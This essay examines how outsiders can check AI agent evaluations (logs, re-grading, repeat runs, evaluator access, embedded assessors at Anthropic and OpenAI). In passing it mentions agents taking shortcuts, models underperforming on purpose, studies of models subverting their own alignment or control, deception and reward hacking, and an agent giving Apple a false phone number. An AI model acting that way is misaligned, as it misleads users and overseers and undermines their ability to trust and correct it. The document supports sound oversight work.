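According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the Code or by other means, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. An independent team that tests an agent on its own initiative isn't a developer under the Code, but the three properties are still a good standard for its work. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote all three, from design to documentation.

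Open-world evaluations are usually stronger on external validity than on reproducibility. For example, nobody can ask Apple to review the same app again under the same conditions. But even when evaluators can't offer a repeatable run, they can still let others read the logs and redo the grading.

### Four ways to check a result

| Check | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the product | Whether it works, and how well | How the agent made it, and with whose help |
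| Re-read the logs | Whether the agent took a shortcut, got help or met a fault | Anything the log omits, and how often the agent would succeed |
| Re-grade the output | Whether the verdict depends on the grader | Whether the agent could do it again |
| Repeat the run | Whether the first result was a fluke | Why the result changed, if the conditions changed too |

Inspecting the product is usually the easiest check. The users who tried to compile "hello world" with Carlini's compiler needed only the compiler and a few minutes.

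A machine-checked proof is the strongest example of a product that outsiders can inspect. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms, so nobody has to trust the model or follow thousands of lines of reasoning. People still have to check that the proof has no unfinished steps or extra assumptions, and that the theorem and its definitions express the intended problem. For example, Lean would accept a correct proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with or without an outside force, so a reader who sees only "verified" doesn't know which version the agents proved. The check also doesn't cover failed attempts, human help or credit for the idea.

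Re-reading the logs can reveal things that even careful evaluators missed. Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests, for example, missed an incident that it found when it looked again. Logs from long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than one team can read closely. Kapoor and colleagues have released the App Store logs, which they think may hold "interesting things we haven't found yet".

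Re-grading can change a result without any new runs. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from τ-Bench Airline, the average score roughly doubled. To help find those tasks, they gave models the instructions, the log, the agent's submission and the expected answer, but not the original grader's verdict. Hiding that verdict is sensible in any re-grading, because people and models may otherwise defer to it.

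### Why repeating a run is hard

Of the four checks, only repeating the run produces new evidence about how often an agent succeeds. Outside a sandbox, though, the second run is never quite the same test. Websites change their forms and rules, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent with internet access can draw on a growing stock of hints and finished examples. Publishing a probe adds to that stock. A later run may therefore succeed because the task has become easier, or fail only because a website has started blocking agents.

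The original model may also be unavailable, because developers retire old models and can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists stable access, meaning continued access to the same model after newer versions replace it, as important for independent replication. Stable access also makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs, because outsiders can try to reproduce them.

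Evaluators can reduce these problems by recording the date and version of every component and saving a copy of each page the agent visits. They can also run an open-weight model as a control, since they can keep an exact copy of its published weights.

Suppose a commercial model completes a task in 2 of 10 runs in March, and its successor completes it in 6 of 10 in September. If the stored open-weight model, which serves as the control, rises from 1 of 10 to 5 of 10 over the same period, the task has probably become easier, and the successor may be no better than the original. Without the control, readers would probably credit the whole gain to the new model. The comparison would still be rough, because each result comes from only 10 runs.

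If a full repeat is impossible, evaluators can sometimes repeat the decisive step. Anthropic did this when it restarted models from points in the logs of its hacking tests. This can show whether the agent's decision was typical from that point, but not whether the agent would reach that point again.

### Two claims that later checks narrowed

In February 2026, an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to recreate Next.js, a framework for building websites, on top of the build tool Vite. The first blog post advertised 94% coverage of Next.js for $1,100 in model fees. According to Kapoor and colleagues, follow-up analyses found persistent security limitations, and the result might not carry over to other kinds of software because Claude had depended on tests and infrastructure that people had built for both Next.js and Vite.

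These findings are consistent with the 94% coverage figure, because coverage measures how many features the new version reproduces, and a feature can work normally while leaving a website open to attack. The $1,100 is a fair figure for the model's fees, but it leaves out the human work that produced the tests. The project is still good evidence that an agent can cheaply recreate most of a well-tested framework, but it is weak evidence that an agent could build a secure framework, or one without such tests to guide it.

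The second claim was harder for outsiders to check. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability, so most outsiders couldn't repeat its tests. Anthropic's own measurements had also become less precise. As Kapoor and colleagues note, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that the model had saturated many of the company's most concrete tests, which left noisier methods.

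Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Both skills count as "hacking ability", but they call for different preparations. If models are better at exploiting flaws, organisations have less time to install fixes for known ones, while better flaw-finding means software makers should expect many more reports of unknown ones. The review used only public evidence, so it couldn't determine what Anthropic's unpublished logs or new runs would show.

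### The access that checkers need

Anyone can inspect a published product, but outsiders need the full logs to check what happened during the run, and the original output and grading rules to re-grade it. To repeat a run, they need the same model version and enough money and time. To look for deliberate underperformance, they may also need to fine-tune the model or examine its internal activations. A safe harbour can protect outside testers from punishment, but it doesn't give them the records, model access or resources these checks require.

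Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send requests and read outputs, sometimes with the written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| 2 | Limited internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
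| 3 | Full internal data and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The EU Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match the Code's three standards (best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes), but this is not an EU ruling.

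The time available for testing also affects how reliable the results are. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas some assessments last more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can build tests for the particular model and repeat those that went wrong, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there.

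Developers have reasons to limit access. Even next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works with several companies might carry one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with controls that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms and a dedicated contact person. This is plausible, but they argue by analogy and don't test it.

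Even with better access to the final model, evaluators would still miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version couldn't have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may occur while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. This argument is strongest for questions about safety, since an evaluator who wants to know whether a released model can publish an app needs only that model.

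### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work on their premises.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Assessors | Six staff from METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Limited to an agreed scope, in a secure on-site environment |
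| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The assessors see that material and publish evidence and conclusions from it. Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable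 tests matter as well as access.

In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. This protection is important because a veto could hide the existence of a bad result, while a redaction normally hides only part of the evidence. But a redaction can still leave readers unable to check the conclusion.

An earlier review by METR shows both the value of access and this limit. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from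 figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement was accurate, but many readers would have taken it to mean a number well below two, and only someone with the private report could correct them. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence behind it, so readers had to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Trusting METR is still better, because it had less reason to prefer a low number.

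OpenAI's arrangements are narrower and vary by assessor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Both projects mainly concern what models tend to do, so they may not show much about the most a model can do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, and observing "cool off periods".

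NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had said OpenAI would grant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion about access. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

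Delaying publication can be legitimate, for example to allow time to repair a flaw. But a finding published after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it, and one delayed by several months may describe a model that few people still use. Assessors should therefore report when they finished, when they published, who asked for any delay, and what kind of information each redaction removed. Apollo's right to explain its working conditions should make this easier.

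### How much of the log to publish

Developers and testers have three main reasons to keep logs private. Logs can contain trade secrets or personal information, working attacks that others could copy, and answers that may end up in a later model's training data.

How much each reason matters depends on the probe. Contamination is a serious problem for tests that evaluators want to reuse. ISED notes that developers can generate new training material from released questions, so evaluators may have to withhold a large share of them. Contamination matters less for one-off tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan a new task for each study, so publishing the App Store logs did them little harm. Misuse can be a concern even when nothing in the log looks dangerous. The App Store log could help spammers, for example, so warning Apple early was a reasonable response.

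Evaluators rarely have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer or owner of the system. Kirgis and colleagues similarly recommend removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. They want companies to release logs by default with new models, with such controls where necessary, and they note that leading agent benchmarks such as SWE-Bench have begun to publish theirs. Evaluators could combine these ideas as follows:

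1. On the day of publication, release the full report, the record of interventions, and the parts of the log that support or weaken each main claim.
2. Publish a digital fingerprint of the complete log. This is a short code calculated from the file, and any later change to the file would produce a different code.
3. Let a few outside checkers read the complete log, after removing passwords and private data. They should be free to publish their conclusions, including any disagreement.
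4. Send working attacks only to people who can repair the flaw, or to a government body with a role in doing so.
5. Set a date or condition for releasing the rest, such as the retirement of the task, and explain what will stay private permanently.

The fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the log since publication, but not that the log was complete to begin with. Outside checkers can test its completeness by comparing the log with independent records, such as the model provider's bills or the history of the agent's accounts.

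Removing private data also needs care, because it can remove the evidence. An automatic filter that deleted every phone number from the App Store log would have hidden the false number that the agent gave Apple. Replacing each number with a label, such as "phone number, from a range reserved for fiction", would protect real people's details and still let readers find the mistake.
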